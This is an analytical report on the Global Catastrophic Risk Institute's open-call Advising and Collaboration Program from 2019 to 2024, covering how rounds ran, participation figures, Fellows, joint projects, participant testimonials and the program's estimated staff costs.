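# The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's Advising and Collaboration Program: how it worked and what it achieved

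## What the program was and how a round worked

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) is a small think tank that studies the risk of events that would severely harm human civilisation worldwide, such as a nuclear war, a pandemic or a disaster involving artificial intelligence (AI). From 2019 to 2024 it ran six rounds of its Advising and Collaboration Program. Each round started with an open call, a public post inviting anyone interested in the subject to write in, whether for career advice or to help with GCRI's research. Staff then spoke with most of those who wrote, introduced some of them to others in the field and worked with a few on joint projects, many of them about AI. Nearly all the evidence about the program comes from GCRI or from participants whose accounts it chose to publish.

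Seth Baum and Tony Barrett founded the institute in 2011, after meeting at a Society for Risk Analysis conference. GCRI describes its work as a bridge between scholarship and practice in government and industry. Baum was still its executive director in July 2026 (Baum, 2026). The organisation has always been small. In 2018, GCRI reported having about one and a half full-time workers and a budget of around $140,000. By 2020 the budget had grown to about $300,000, and GCRI (2020) wrote that it had no central office and had built itself for remote collaboration from the start.

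The program came out of GCRI's attempt to grow. Late in 2018, Baum wrote that GCRI had done good work at a small scale and might be at a turning point. It wanted to raise $1.5 million, mostly to pay its three leaders for three years. It already had $250,000, enough to cover Baum and Robert de Neufville, its director of communications, for research and outreach on AI during 2019. The first open call was in May 2019. In its summary of that round, GCRI said that the previous year's funding had made the program possible. It called the program "a bit of an experiment" because it didn't know how many people would respond or whether the conversations would be useful to either side.

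A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do as much good as they can with their time and money, asked what GCRI hoped to get from the call. De Neufville replied in *GCRI Call for Advisees and Collaborators* that GCRI wanted to encourage talented people to make careers in global catastrophic risk, and that it saw building the community as an important part of its job. GCRI would also get to know the people who were interested. In GCRI's *2019 Annual Report* (2019), Baum also described the program as practice for a larger GCRI, because it had required a very small staff to deal regularly with many people.

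### The steps of a round

GCRI posted the call on its website, usually announced it in its newsletter, and in the first three rounds also put it on the Effective Altruism Forum. Other organisations helped publicise it. GCRI's *Summary of the 2021 Advising and Collaboration Program* (2021) thanks three in particular: the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the mentoring scheme WANBAM (Women and Non-Binary Altruism Mentorship) and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies. The 2022 and 2023 calls had no deadline, and GCRI expected to keep them open for a summer or several months.

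To apply, people only had to send an email. In 2019 GCRI asked them to include a short description of their background and interests, what they hoped to get out of the contact, a CV or a link to a professional website, and where they lived. In 2021 it also welcomed ideas for how they could contribute to its projects, and in 2022 it began to ask how they had heard of the program.

For most people, the next step was a one-on-one advising call with GCRI staff by phone or video. Some exchanges ended before a call, since GCRI told people that taking part could mean only a few emails. The first round also included group calls on particular themes, and in 2023 GCRI said it would put more emphasis on group conversations so that people with related backgrounds could meet.

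GCRI published testimonials from six participants in the 2021 round, which give some idea of what the calls were like. Manon Gouiran, a research intern in Switzerland, wanted to do research but had not settled on a topic, and she talked with Baum about whether to take a PhD. When Baum could not answer a question, he found someone who could and made the introduction. GCRI regularly made such private introductions, both between participants and to other people in its network. Dakota Norris, a master's student in Canada, first wrote to GCRI in 2019 with an interest in the business side of the subject. He received long reading lists and introductions to several people in the field, then came back in later rounds after his interests had moved to Indigenous communities and climate change.

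Joint work, when it happened, tended to grow out of these conversations. Aaron Martin, a doctoral student in sociology at Rutgers University, wrote to GCRI about a possible collaboration. After several conversations with staff about shared interests, he agreed to help write a study of American policy on asteroids and comets, for which GCRI had already worked out many of the main ideas. Allan Suresh, an undergraduate in India, had been looking for an internship. GCRI had none to offer, so he answered the open call and named a project he had seen there. He commented on a nearly finished paper, and Baum later invited him to join a second project at an earlier stage. These accounts from satisfied participants describe the program at its most involved, since someone who had a single call and heard nothing more would have had little reason to write one.

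GCRI screened almost no one out at entry. In *Summary of the 2024 Advising and Collaboration Program*, Baum (2024) wrote, "There is practically no barrier to entry in the program," and GCRI had used the same words three years earlier. It welcomed people from any field, from undergraduates to senior professionals. GCRI warned in the first call that it could not engage with everyone, and some people who wrote in later rounds never had a conversation. The summaries give no reason, so it is unclear whether GCRI turned these people down or they stopped replying. GCRI mainly selected people at the project stage, when it looked for those who fitted a particular project.

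After that first email, participants followed no set path or curriculum. The program had no fixed length, and taking part did not come with a stipend. In 2021 GCRI introduced the title of GCRI Fellow, which nobody could apply for and which it gave to notable collaborators for work they had already done.

### The six calls

The format changed little from year to year, but the topics varied, partly in line with the funding. The most regular funder was Gordon Irlam, who gave GCRI $250,000 for its work on AI in 2020. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also supported the 2021 round.

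| Call | What it covered | Funding GCRI credited |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Any global catastrophic risk | Money received in 2018 |
| January 2020 | Nine AI projects only | Gordon Irlam |
| May 2021 | Any risk, with nine listed projects | Gordon Irlam, Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| May 2022 | Any risk, with no project list | Gordon Irlam |
| August 2023 | Any risk, with five themes | Gordon Irlam |
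| September 2024 | Any risk | None named in the summary |

The 2019 call was broad, but GCRI was most interested in people who worked on the social and policy side of AI or on what it called cross-risk evaluation and prioritization, which means comparing catastrophic risks to decide where effort should go. It wanted to hear from students planning a career and from established professionals wondering how their expertise might apply to the field. De Neufville also invited organisations looking for staff to get in touch, in case someone in GCRI's network would suit them.

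In its next call, in January 2020, GCRI took inquiries only about the AI projects that Irlam's donation paid for, and asked people with other interests to wait for a broader call later in the year. It specified whom it was looking for on each project. One project was an update of its 2017 survey of groups trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that could match people across most kinds of thinking. GCRI considered this a good task for students, because it involved searching in detail for new groups and revising the descriptions of old ones. GCRI most wanted to find people for two other projects. One was about the corporate governance of AI, particularly how to get companies to develop AI in the public interest when that would cost them money. The other was about how to get the groups that build AI to adopt safety techniques, which people outside those groups often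 devise.

In 2021 GCRI opened the program to every kind of risk again, but five of the nine projects were still directly about AI, including projects on AI policy, military uses of AI, and the place of animals and other nonhumans in AI ethics. Another project was about the risk that a government would mistake an exploding asteroid for a nuclear attack and retaliate. GCRI had already built a model of this risk and wanted a student or early-career researcher to help refine it. Other projects had barely begun. For one on the transfer of safety techniques, GCRI said it had found very little relevant research and asked for suggestions as well as help.

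In the 2022 call, GCRI referred people to its publications and topics instead of listing projects. It suggested that newcomers first read a post in which Baum had collected the advice he gave most often in earlier rounds.

For 2023, GCRI chose five themes: diversity and inclusion in the field, AI governance, AI politics, public scholarship, and students and early-career professionals. It included AI governance because recent advances in AI had created new opportunities for such work, while the subject remained hard for newcomers to learn. GCRI used "AI politics" to mean the dispute over whether AI poses a catastrophic risk and whether people should be discussing that risk at all, and it offered support to people whose work involved them in this dispute. Compared with the project lists of 2020 and 2021, the themes focused more on helping people with their careers than on finding help for GCRI's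 own research. GCRI's *August 2023 Newsletter* (2023) made clear that the themes did not restrict who could join. GCRI's *Open Call for Advisees and Collaborators, September 2024* (2024) was again open to any aspect of global catastrophic risk and to people at any career point, anywhere in the world.

In 2019 and 2020, GCRI had some preference for people in the United States or elsewhere in the Americas, for logistical reasons, but it had dropped this preference by 2021. GCRI told collaborators in 2019 that it could not afford to fund them. From 2020 to 2022, it had small amounts of money for people who worked on its projects. In the 2020 round, it paid a few participants who had made substantial contributions to its AI projects, while others did such work as volunteers (GCRI 2020). The 2023 call contains no offer of funding.

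### Who ran it

The program depended on very few people. De Neufville handled inquiries in 2019 and 2020, and McKenna Fitzgerald took over for 2021 and 2022. Fitzgerald had joined GCRI in 2020 as project manager and research assistant. GCRI's *January Newsletter* had advertised that post alongside the 2020 call and credited the same donation for both. De Neufville left in December 2021, and GCRI's *2021 Annual Report* (2021) announced Fitzgerald's promotion to deputy director.

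About a year later Fitzgerald and Andrea Owe, a researcher on AI ethics, also left. That reduced the team to its two founders, according to GCRI's annual report for 2023, and from then on people who answered the call wrote to Baum directly. Barrett then gave up his post as director of research for a job in the US government and stayed on only as a senior advisor. GCRI ended 2024 with what Baum called "our smallest team ever". It therefore had less staff time for the last two rounds than in 2021, when Fitzgerald managed the round and de Neufville was still there.

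### How many rounds there were

GCRI planned two rounds in 2020 but probably held only one. The second was to open with the broader call promised in January, and GCRI still expected to hold it by the end of the year when it summarized the January-to-July round. However, GCRI's index of past rounds has a single entry for 2020, and its annual report for that year mentions only one new round. In May 2021 GCRI wrote that it was hosting the program for the third time, which leaves room for only one round each in 2019 and 2020. The later calls fit this count, with 2022 as the fourth annual program, 2023 as the fifth and 2024 as the sixth.

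Searches turn up no announcement of a round in 2025 or 2026.

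## How many people took part, 2019 to 2024

After each round, GCRI published figures on how many people wrote in, how many of them it spoke to and how many introductions it made. The largest round was in 2021, when 96 people answered the call and GCRI spoke to 81 of them. The smallest was in 2024, when it spoke to 23 of the 28 people who responded. The table's 2019 figures come from the annual report, which has no count of respondents or countries, so the figure of 77 respondents is an estimate based on a comparison GCRI made two years later.

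| Round | Counting period | Respondents | People GCRI spoke to | Advising calls | Private introductions | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | From May | About 77 (estimate) | Over 50 | 40 | 27 | – |
| 2020 | January to July | 60 | 36 (60%) | 41 | 13 | Over 17 |
| 2021 | 12 May to 31 October | 96 | 81 (84%) | 99 | 44 | Over 24 |
| 2022 | 17 May to 15 October | 73 | 48 (66%) | 54 | 22 | Over 26 |
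| 2023 | 14 August to 10 October | 50 | 43 (86%) | 44 | 54 | 15 |
| 2024 | 22 September to 9 November | 28 | 23 (82%) | At least 23 | 16 | 13 |

GCRI's documents give different participant numbers for 2020 and 2022. In its summary of the 2020 round, GCRI (2020) reported speaking to 36 people who had answered the call and another nine at EAGx Virtual, an online effective altruism conference. That makes 45, but in its annual report later that year GCRI (2020) put the number at 50. The other five may have got in touch after July, or GCRI may have rounded up. The difference for 2022 looks like a slip, since GCRI's *Summary of the 2022 Advising and Collaboration Program* (2022) lists 48 people and 54 calls, whereas GCRI's *2022 Annual Report* (2022) lists 54 people. The table uses the figures from the summaries, which are more detailed.

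GCRI's yearly counts of the people it spoke to from 2020 to 2024 add up to 231, but anyone who took part in more than one round, as Dakota Norris did, would be counted more than once. When people wrote after a call had closed, GCRI offered to include them in its next round, so some may be counted in a later year. Some participants already knew GCRI, such as Jia Yuan Loke, a research associate in Singapore who had been in touch with it at university and got back in contact through the 2019 round. GCRI also welcomed inquiries outside the program at any time, but the yearly figures seem to leave these out, apart from six people in 2023 who wrote in separately from the call.

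### Calls and introductions

Most participants seem to have had only one advising call. In 2021 GCRI held 99 calls with 81 people. If each person had at least one, at most 18 had more than one. By the same reasoning, at most six people had more than one call in 2022, and at most one person did in 2023. In GCRI's *June Newsletter* (2022), Baum described participation as anything from a one-time call upwards. It is unclear whether GCRI counted meetings about joint projects as advising calls, so people who worked with it may have had more contact than these counts include.

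The 2019 round relied more on groups. Besides the 40 one-on-one sessions, GCRI held three group advising sessions, five themed group calls and one in-person meeting. It wrote that it had "interacted with" more than 50 people, though it may not have spoken with all of them. With only 40 one-on-one sessions, more than ten of these people must have had contact with GCRI only in a group or in some other way.

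The share of respondents GCRI spoke to did not fall as its team shrank. It was highest in 2023, after McKenna Fitzgerald and Andrea Owe had left, although GCRI had far fewer people to answer that year than in 2021. In 2022, when Fitzgerald was still handling inquiries, GCRI did not speak to 25 of the 73 respondents. The share was lowest in 2020. The pandemic disrupted that round at first, but GCRI wrote that it ran the program more or less as planned, so the pandemic may explain only part of the low share.

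GCRI made more introductions per person in the later rounds. In 2020 it made about one for every three respondents it spoke to, and in 2021 and 2022 about one for every two. In 2023 it made 54 introductions for 43 people, or about 1.3 each, probably because it emphasized group conversations that year. It held three group calls for networking and discussion (GCRI 2023). The ratio fell to 0.7 in 2024, which was still higher than in any round before 2023. GCRI does not separate introductions between two participants, which could help both, from introductions to people outside the program.

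These are all counts of activity. A call counts once whether it changed someone's plans or only covered what they already knew, and an introduction counts even if the two people never spoke again. The number of respondents also depends on publicity, since joining took one email and an announcement by a large organisation such as 80,000 Hours could reach many people. The figures don't show what participants would have done without the program. Someone keen enough to write to a think tank might have found similar advice elsewhere.

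### The fall in numbers after 2021

GCRI received about as many responses a week in 2024 (4.0) as in 2021 (3.9). The number of respondents fell by 71% between those years, but the counting period also shrank, from almost 25 weeks to seven. The weekly rate was 3.4 in 2022 and 5.3 in 2023, leaving out the six people who wrote in separately.

The weekly rate probably makes the short rounds look better than they were, because people are most likely to reply just after a call goes out, when GCRI and other organisations have recently announced it. GCRI has not published week-by-week numbers. If the 96 responses in 2021 had arrived evenly over the 25 weeks, about 27 would have come in the first seven, almost the same as the 28 in 2024. If half had come in those seven weeks, the 2024 response would be about 40% lower than the 48 in 2021. In 2019, de Neufville thanked forum readers for "the great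 response so far" within about two months of the call, which hints at an early rush but is weak evidence, since people tend to write such things anyway. Still, an even flow of replies over 25 weeks seems unlikely, so interest had probably fallen somewhat by 2024.

The comparison between 2021 and 2022 is fairer, because GCRI opened both calls in mid-May and counted participation over 25 weeks in 2021 and 22 weeks in 2022. Respondents fell by 24%, the number of people GCRI spoke to fell by 41%, and introductions halved. This was a real drop, and it came before GCRI lost most of its staff. GCRI doesn't explain it, but one possible cause is that the 2022 call had no list of projects to attract people with particular skills. GCRI was also busy with public commentary about nuclear war after Russia invaded Ukraine that February.

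The totals for the last two rounds may be low partly because GCRI could handle only so many people. The 2023 call had no deadline, but GCRI stopped counting after eight weeks, when it had heard from 50 people and had a team of two. If it had kept counting until the winter, the total would almost certainly have been higher.

The dates of the first two rounds are less exact. In 2020, GCRI counted responses from January to July but stopped taking new participants for that round on 9 June. That suggests a rate of at most about three a week. GCRI had also limited that call to its AI projects. In 2019, the call was still open in early July, and GCRI's results appeared in the November edition of *EA Organization Updates* (2019), a monthly collection of news from effective altruism groups. Without a closing date, any weekly rate for 2019 would be a guess.

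### GCRI's claims about 2021

GCRI called the 2021 program its most successful yet, comparing it with "any previous year" on introductions, people spoken to and inquiries, though the program had run for only two years before that.

It claimed 60% more introductions, and this is correct. The previous high was 27 in 2019, and 44 is 63% more than that.

GCRI also claimed to have spoken to more than twice as many people as before. The 81 people it spoke to are more than twice the 36 respondents from 2020, but not twice the 50 people given in its 2020 annual report or the "more than 50" in its 2019 one. Its 2021 annual report limited the claim to respondents, which would exclude the nine people from the 2020 conference. For 2019, the claim is true only if GCRI spoke to no more than 40 respondents. It held exactly 40 one-on-one sessions that year, so it may have compared only people who had one-on-one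 conversations, in which case 81 is just over twice the 2019 figure. By the looser count it used in 2019, the increase was at most about 60%.

The claim of 25% more inquiries is harder to check. The 96 inquiries in 2021 were 60% more than the 60 in 2020, so GCRI must have been comparing them with 2019. If 96 was a 25% increase, there were about 77 inquiries in 2019, which is the estimate in the table. If the estimate is right, the first round was the second largest, slightly ahead of 2022. But the estimate can't confirm GCRI's claim, because it assumes the claim is true.

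### Who wrote in and what they asked about

GCRI heard from people in many countries, but a large share lived in the United States or the United Kingdom. GCRI wrote that most respondents were in those two countries in 2021 and 2022. The share was about half in 2023 and 13 out of 28 in 2024. The change may be small, since "most" could mean only slightly more than half. The other 15 respondents in 2024 came from 11 countries, including Colombia, Nigeria and Serbia. Earlier respondents included people in Jordan, Rwanda and Nepal. Respondents came from fewer countries in 2023 and 2024 than in 2021 and 2022, but there were also fewer respondents.

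From 2020 to 2022 GCRI described respondents as ranging from undergraduates to senior professionals, without saying how many were in each group. Probably more of them were junior than senior. In a 2021 GCRI post of common advice, Baum wrote that many participants were students and early-career professionals. Four of the six people who gave testimonials that year were students or interns, but GCRI also published accounts from an international relations scholar and a specialist at a foundation. Six volunteers are too small a sample to show much about the other 90 respondents.

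The summaries from 2020 onwards include no figures on gender or ethnicity. GCRI had encouraged people from underrepresented groups to apply since the first call, and late in 2020 it wrote that it was exploring ways to use the program to make the field more demographically diverse. The published numbers don't show whether it succeeded.

GCRI counted how many people were interested in each topic in three of the rounds. People could name several topics, and in 2020 the 60 respondents expressed interest in projects 80 times. The most popular topic was the corporate governance of AI, with 19 people, followed by the survey of artificial general intelligence projects and a project on international institutions, with 14 each. Ten people were interested in national security. Corporate governance was one of GCRI's two priorities for the round, and the other, the adoption of safety techniques, attracted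 eight people.

In 2021, 39 of the 96 respondents were interested in the AI policy project, which GCRI had described as a mix of research on which policies could affect catastrophic risk and outreach to influence policymaking already under way. Twenty-one people were interested in a project on China and the United States, 16 in national security, and 15 in the place of nonhumans in AI ethics. Only four were interested in the transfer of safety techniques, half as many as the year before, even though the round was much larger. The projects on expert judgment and on asteroids and comets interested two people each. An open call was evidently better for finding people for broad subjects such as AI policy than for specialised ones.

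In 2022 the most common interest was learning more about global catastrophic risk, which 17 of the 73 respondents named. Eleven were interested in AI ethics, ten in AI policy, seven in AI governance and five in AI scenarios. Seven named biosecurity and pandemics, and five named nuclear security. GCRI wrote in its annual report that most participants were interested in AI ethics, AI policy or nuclear war risk. The three closest categories (AI ethics, AI policy and nuclear security) total at most 26 people, or 36% of respondents. Those 26 would be a bare majority of the 48 people GCRI spoke to if it spoke to all of them and none named two of these topics.

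About half of the participants in 2023 were pursuing careers in AI governance. GCRI linked this to the attention large language models had brought to AI policy, but its call had also listed AI governance as a theme, so the round would have attracted such people anyway. Others were interested in subjects such as the legal issues around catastrophic risk and extremists who might try to cause a catastrophe. For 2024, Baum listed AI governance, biosecurity, climate change, international relations and public opinion about catastrophic risk as interests, but did not say how many people were interested in each.

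## What participants went on to do

Most participants got advice from GCRI but did no substantial joint work with it. In 2021, the busiest year, eight participants contributed enough to its projects for GCRI to name them Fellows. Four participants presented research at a conference that December, but the papers they planned do not appear in GCRI's or Baum's publication lists. One participant says they got a job largely because of GCRI's network. Most of the detailed accounts come from the 2021 round, so there is much less evidence about what participants did after other rounds.

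### The Fellows

In 2021, GCRI named 12 Fellows from seven countries. They ranged from undergraduates to senior professionals, and their contributions included research, policy outreach, and program development. According to GCRI, eight had taken part in that year's round of the program and two in earlier rounds. GCRI mentions no link between the other two and the program.

About one in ten of the 81 respondents GCRI spoke to in 2021 became a Fellow. The share who did any joint work was probably higher, because GCRI kept the title for significant contributions and wrote that it had collaborated with many participants. Many respondents had written in for advice on how to enter the field and may never have wanted a joint project, so the low share of Fellows doesn't show that the program failed the other 73.

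In 2022 GCRI worked with fewer people and chose four Fellows. Their subjects included nuclear war and misinformation, public health, and artificial general intelligence. GCRI's summary leaves out their names and how many of them had answered the open call. Even if all four had, they would be only 8% of the 48 people GCRI spoke to, slightly below the 2021 share. Andreas Vilhelmsson may have been one of the four, but the only evidence is the subject and timing of a paper he published with Baum in September 2023, on how public health workers should address nuclear winter.

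GCRI mentions no Fellows in its summary of the 2023 round, and searches turn up no announcement of a class for that year. The title returned a year later, when Baum (2024), in *2024 GCRI Fellowship Program*, named three people:

- Orlanda Gill, who worked at British Pugwash and the Joseph Rotblat Trust, a related peace charity, was collaborating with GCRI on international peace and on building up the field in Japan and South Korea.
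- Stephen Shore, a professor who directs the school of risk science at Georgia State University, was working on links with the insurance industry and on undergraduate education.
- Zakariyau Yusuf, who leads the Tech Governance Project in Abuja, was working to expand the field in Africa.

Shore and Yusuf already ran organisations or departments of their own, so these were partnerships between established professionals more than first steps into the field. Baum doesn't say whether any of the three came through the open call, so the only Fellows known to have come through the program are the ten from 2021.

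### The 2021 projects

Five of the six people who gave testimonials in 2021 were working on joint projects with GCRI. Three of the four main projects led to presentations at that year's annual meeting of the Society for Risk Analysis, the main professional society for people who study risk.

Aaron Martin and GCRI studied three decades of American policy on asteroids and comets to learn why governments pay attention to some catastrophic risks. They drew on psychology, political science, astronomy, sociology and risk analysis. Martin thought that few sociologists worked in the field outside universities, and that they could help explain the social and political conditions in which these risks arise. He and GCRI planned to submit the paper to a journal soon after the conference.

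Manon Gouiran and Dakota Norris were studying together whether moral circle expansion could help society manage global catastrophic risks. Moral circle expansion means widening the range of beings whose interests people consider. Gouiran wrote that they were preparing a paper, and Norris also expected the work to lead to a publication.

Uliana Certan, an early-career international relations scholar, joined GCRI's research on military uses of AI. She was preparing a poster and had joined several group projects, one as a lead author. When she told Baum she had never done a particular task, he encouraged her to try it.

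Allan Suresh commented on a nearly finished paper about the transfer of AI safety techniques. He then worked with Baum and Andrea Owe on ethical frameworks that developers could build into AI systems. When he wrote his testimonial, they were still exchanging ideas and had not decided what the project would cover.

At the December 2021 conference, GCRI was involved in three presentations, each led by one or more early-career researchers from that year's round. The four presenters match Martin, Certan, Gouiran and Norris, who all mention the meeting in their testimonials and had not attended before. GCRI's *Society for Risk Analysis Meetings* lists the presentations as posters, which researchers often use to show work still in progress. Presenting gave these participants experience of a professional conference within months of joining the program, and the posters are the clearest finished product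 of the 2021 projects.

Late in 2021, GCRI wrote that the year's collaborations should produce "multiple co-authored research papers", some of them with early-career authors. But none of the four projects had led to a paper listed in GCRI's *Publications* by November 2025, or in Baum's *Publications*, his own list of research, by July 2026. Searches for the papers on asteroid and comet policy, moral circle expansion and military AI also turn up nothing. A participant could have published a version without Baum, or under a very different title, but his list would almost certainly include any paper he co-authored.

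In August 2026, Baum and four colleagues published *The Complex Relationship Between Militaries and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a report on how armed forces affect these risks through technology, the environment and other routes. On his homepage, Baum says the four have deep backgrounds in military affairs and international security, but he does not name them. The report's subject is close to that of Certan's poster, but it came out almost five years later and covers much more than AI, so the similarity is not enough to link the two.

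GCRI hasn't explained why the papers did not appear. Staff losses may have been part of the reason. McKenna Fitzgerald, who was Certan's mentor, and Owe, who was working with Suresh, both left about a year after the conference. Student collaborators also had other demands on their time. Suresh wrote that Baum told him to finish his college work first whenever it clashed with their project, an approach that meant projects could easily stall. Many research projects, including those of full-time academics, never reach a journal.

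### Papers from other rounds

The 2020 round may have been more successful. GCRI published work on two subjects from that year's call, the survey of artificial general intelligence projects and the corporate governance of AI. Fitzgerald, Aaron Boddy and Baum released the new survey as a GCRI technical report in 2020. They found 72 projects in 37 countries, up from 45 projects in 30 countries in 2017, partly because they had improved the search method. Peter Cihon, Jonas Schuett and Baum published a paper on corporate governance in the journal *Information* in 2021. It covers nine types of actors that can influence how companies develop AI, including workers, investors and governments. That year they also published a paper on certification for AI with Moritz Kleinaltenkamp.

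GCRI wrote in its annual report that the growth of its team and of the program had made its research highly collaborative, but it did not say there which co-authors had come through the program. Boddy, Cihon, Schuett and Kleinaltenkamp could have answered the 2020 call or met GCRI in some other way. The papers published in 2021 are unlikely to have come out of that year's round, since most of the research would have been under way before the call opened in May.

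Baum's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) gives some reason for doubt. It uses an asterisk to mark co-authors who worked as his advisee, assistant or intern. Only four journal articles have one, three from 2013 and one from 2018, all before the program began. Baum may not think of people who joined GCRI's projects as his advisees, particularly if they were already experienced researchers, so some participants may have published with him without being marked. The four marked articles do show that he was already publishing with junior co-authors before there was an open call.

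Owe, for example, took the older route into GCRI, starting in 2018 with an internship for her master's degree in philosophy. She did contract work on AI ethics in 2020, and GCRI then hired her full-time. By the end of 2021 she had three publications on AI and nonhumans, all written with Baum. Owe was paid for her research and had more time for it than a student volunteer could offer, which may explain much of the difference between her record and those of the 2021 participants, although hers is only one case.

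A 2021 GCRI Fellow probably wrote *All-Hazards Policy for Global Catastrophic Risk* (2023), a substantial GCRI report on policies that would address several catastrophic risks at once. GCRI tagged its announcement of the 2021 Fellows with the name of the report's author, Rumtin Sepasspour, which suggests that Sepasspour was one of them. But Sepasspour could have been one of the two Fellows with no stated link to the program.

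### What participants said they gained

In their testimonials, participants most often mention gaining confidence about what to do next. Gouiran became more certain of her career plans. Suresh had doubted that he could contribute much to AI safety, and wrote that working with GCRI helped him reaffirm his decision to try. He had also asked Baum about the best ways into technical safety research. Certan had triple-majored in international and global studies, politics and economics, then struggled to choose a specialism. She found one in military AI, and GCRI supported her plan to go to graduate school.

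Participants also described learning how to do research. Gouiran learned from Baum what kinds of conclusions she could draw from existing literature and how to write a good paper. Martin, who was already a doctoral student, valued contact with other disciplines and said that GCRI's introductions had led to possible collaborations. These gains are modest and believable, but they are hard to check from outside, and people who had been in the program for only a few months could not yet know how much it would affect their careers.

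GCRI published all six testimonials to describe the program to others, and Certan's and Gouiran's end by recommending it. Five of the six authors were still working with GCRI when they wrote. Certan and Gouiran called Baum a mentor, and early-career researchers may depend on a mentor for references and introductions. They had good reasons to be generous, even if they were sincere. The closest thing to a complaint is Suresh's disappointment that GCRI had no internships. The six authors don't include anyone who found the advice useless, or who hoped for a project and didn't get one.

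Several participants also had help from other organisations. Certan had read 80,000 Hours' career advice and joined the effective altruism community before she heard of GCRI. She then got a place on WANBAM's mentoring scheme. WANBAM's Kathryn Mecrow-Flynn introduced her to Fitzgerald, one of the scheme's mentors, so it is hard to separate what Certan gained from the scheme from what she gained from GCRI's program. Gouiran was starting a summer research project with the Swiss Existential Risk Initiative, which trains people to work on such risks, when she answered the call. GCRI had also helped that organisation find mentors. For these participants, the program was part of a network of groups that sent newcomers to each other.

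Jia Yuan Loke moved back to Singapore in April 2019 to become a research associate at Singapore Management University's Centre for AI and Data Governance. This was a month before GCRI's first call, when the program did not yet exist, so the program did not lead to the job. In an account that GCRI published that year, Loke described the centre as fairly new and mainly concerned with Singapore law, whereas Loke's own work on AI policy emphasized global catastrophic risk. The program could offer Loke contact with people who shared that interest.

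### Two cases

Courtney Tee's account describes the most concrete outcome. Tee had just finished a graduate degree and was becoming interested in catastrophic risk, but had no track record in the field and little idea how to start a career in it. GCRI discussed possible early-career moves with Tee and made introductions to people with similar interests. About a year after the first call, Tee got a job in measurement and strategy at a peacemaking organisation that focuses on weapons of mass destruction and major political conflicts. Tee credits this "in large part" to the network that GCRI helped to build. The testimonial lists Tee as a monitoring and evaluation specialist at the One Earth Future Foundation.

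Tee's dates don't quite fit the 2021 round. Tee's first call came a year before the new job, and GCRI had published the testimonials by its 2021 annual report, which came out before the December conference. The call would therefore have been in 2020, well before the 2021 round opened in May. Tee probably joined through the 2020 round or wrote to GCRI separately, and stayed in touch. If so, GCRI's advice took about a year to lead to a job, and a summary written at the end of a round would not have included it.

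The job is a much firmer result than a feeling of confidence. Tee explains how GCRI helped, but does not say whether someone GCRI introduced told Tee about the vacancy, recommended Tee for it or only gave general advice. Tee also had a new graduate degree and called the job lucky. Tee would quite possibly have found similar work without GCRI, perhaps later. Tee has since tried to help other young professionals in the same way, which GCRI's counts of calls and introductions would not include.

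Norris's involvement was longer and less direct. In 2019, when he was still interested in the business side of the field, people he met through GCRI gave him detailed comments on his ideas. He proposed research topics, joined discussions on special subjects, gave feedback on an article that GCRI was about to submit, and volunteered a few hours to format another. These small tasks let him see how the organisation worked before either side committed to a project.

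Norris is a member of the Gwich'in First Nation in Canada. His interests changed because of a job in research and management on Indigenous development and climate change, which led him to ask how Indigenous topics and global catastrophic risk might be connected. He took this question back to GCRI, where staff again discussed possible projects with him. They then worked with him on each stage of the one he chose, from setting its scope to finding literature and thinking through the ethics behind different ideas. By late 2021 he was a GCRI Fellow, preparing the poster with Gouiran while doing a master's degree and studying energy security in Indigenous communities.

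A single advising call in 2019 could not have done this, because Norris had not yet found the question he ended up working on, which came from a job outside the program. GCRI contributed by taking him back after his interests had changed and by spending far more time on him than it could have spent on most of the people who wrote in.

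## What GCRI concluded about the model

GCRI concluded that career advising costs little, that many people who want it can't get it, and that it can help an organisation's own research. It also came to believe that a remote program open to anyone suits a field as varied as global catastrophic risk. The claims about cost and remote work have the best support. The claim about research holds mainly for 2020, when GCRI could pay some participants. GCRI drew most of these lessons from the first three rounds, often in posts that also asked for donations, so it had a reason to present the program favourably.

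### The cost of advising

In its 2019 annual report, GCRI wrote that it had run the program for very little money, and that its main expense was a $150 subscription to a phone service. That figure leaves out staff time, which the table below roughly estimates for two rounds. The estimate assumes 90 minutes of staff time for each one-on-one call (45 minutes on the call and 45 to prepare and follow up), four hours for each group call or meeting, and 15 minutes for each inquiry and each introduction.

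| Activity | 2019 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| One-on-one calls | 60 hours (40 calls) | 149 hours (99 calls) |
| Group calls and meetings | 36 hours (9 events) | None reported |
| Introductions | 7 hours (27) | 11 hours (44) |
| Inquiries | 19 hours (about 77) | 24 hours (96) |
| Total | 122 hours | 184 hours |

On these assumptions, the 2019 round took about three weeks of one person's working time and the 2021 round took four to five. GCRI spent about $93,000 per full-time worker in 2018, or $47 an hour over a 2,000-hour year. At that rate, staff time in 2019 cost about $5,700, which was nearly 40 times the cost of the phone subscription but only about 2% of GCRI's $250,000 annual budget. Even if the hours were double this estimate, the share would be under 5%, so GCRI was right that advising is cheap.

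Joint projects took much more staff time per person. In a testimonial GCRI published, Uliana Certan praised staff for taking calls and looking over her work. If each of the eight Fellows from the 2021 round took an hour of staff time a week for 20 weeks, GCRI spent 160 hours on them, almost as much as it spent on advising everyone that year.

### Demand for career support

GCRI thought the response in 2019 showed large unmet demand for help with careers in the field, especially in places with little local community. Jia Yuan Loke, a researcher in Singapore whose colleagues mostly worked on other questions, fits this description. As further evidence of demand, GCRI reported that people were asking to join the next round before it opened.

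People did want the program's help, but it's less clear that they couldn't get it elsewhere. Joining took one email, so a response shows interest but doesn't show that the person lacked other options. Some of the 2021 participants were already getting help from other groups. That year GCRI also helped four organisations find mentors for their own fellowship programs, so newcomers had a growing number of alternatives.

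The evidence on places without a local community is weaker still. GCRI found that most respondents in the 2020 round lived in North America or Europe, and later rounds were similar. People elsewhere may have wanted help just as much but never heard of the call, because GCRI publicised it through networks that were strongest in North America and Europe. An introduction is plausibly worth more to someone in Rwanda or Nepal than to someone in London, but GCRI published nothing that would test this.

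### Advising alongside research

After the 2020 round, GCRI argued that its work with newcomers and its research had helped each other, though it acknowledged that people might expect them to compete for time. It said that participants had contributed significantly to its AI projects, and that having more money had allowed it to work with them more closely than in 2019. It regretted that the money was limited and thanked those who had worked as volunteers.

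Later that year GCRI reported great success with paying collaborators for part-time and temporary work, which had given it access to talented people, including some who weren't available full-time. It planned to expand the practice in 2021 and, if it had the funds, to hire one or more of its best collaborators.

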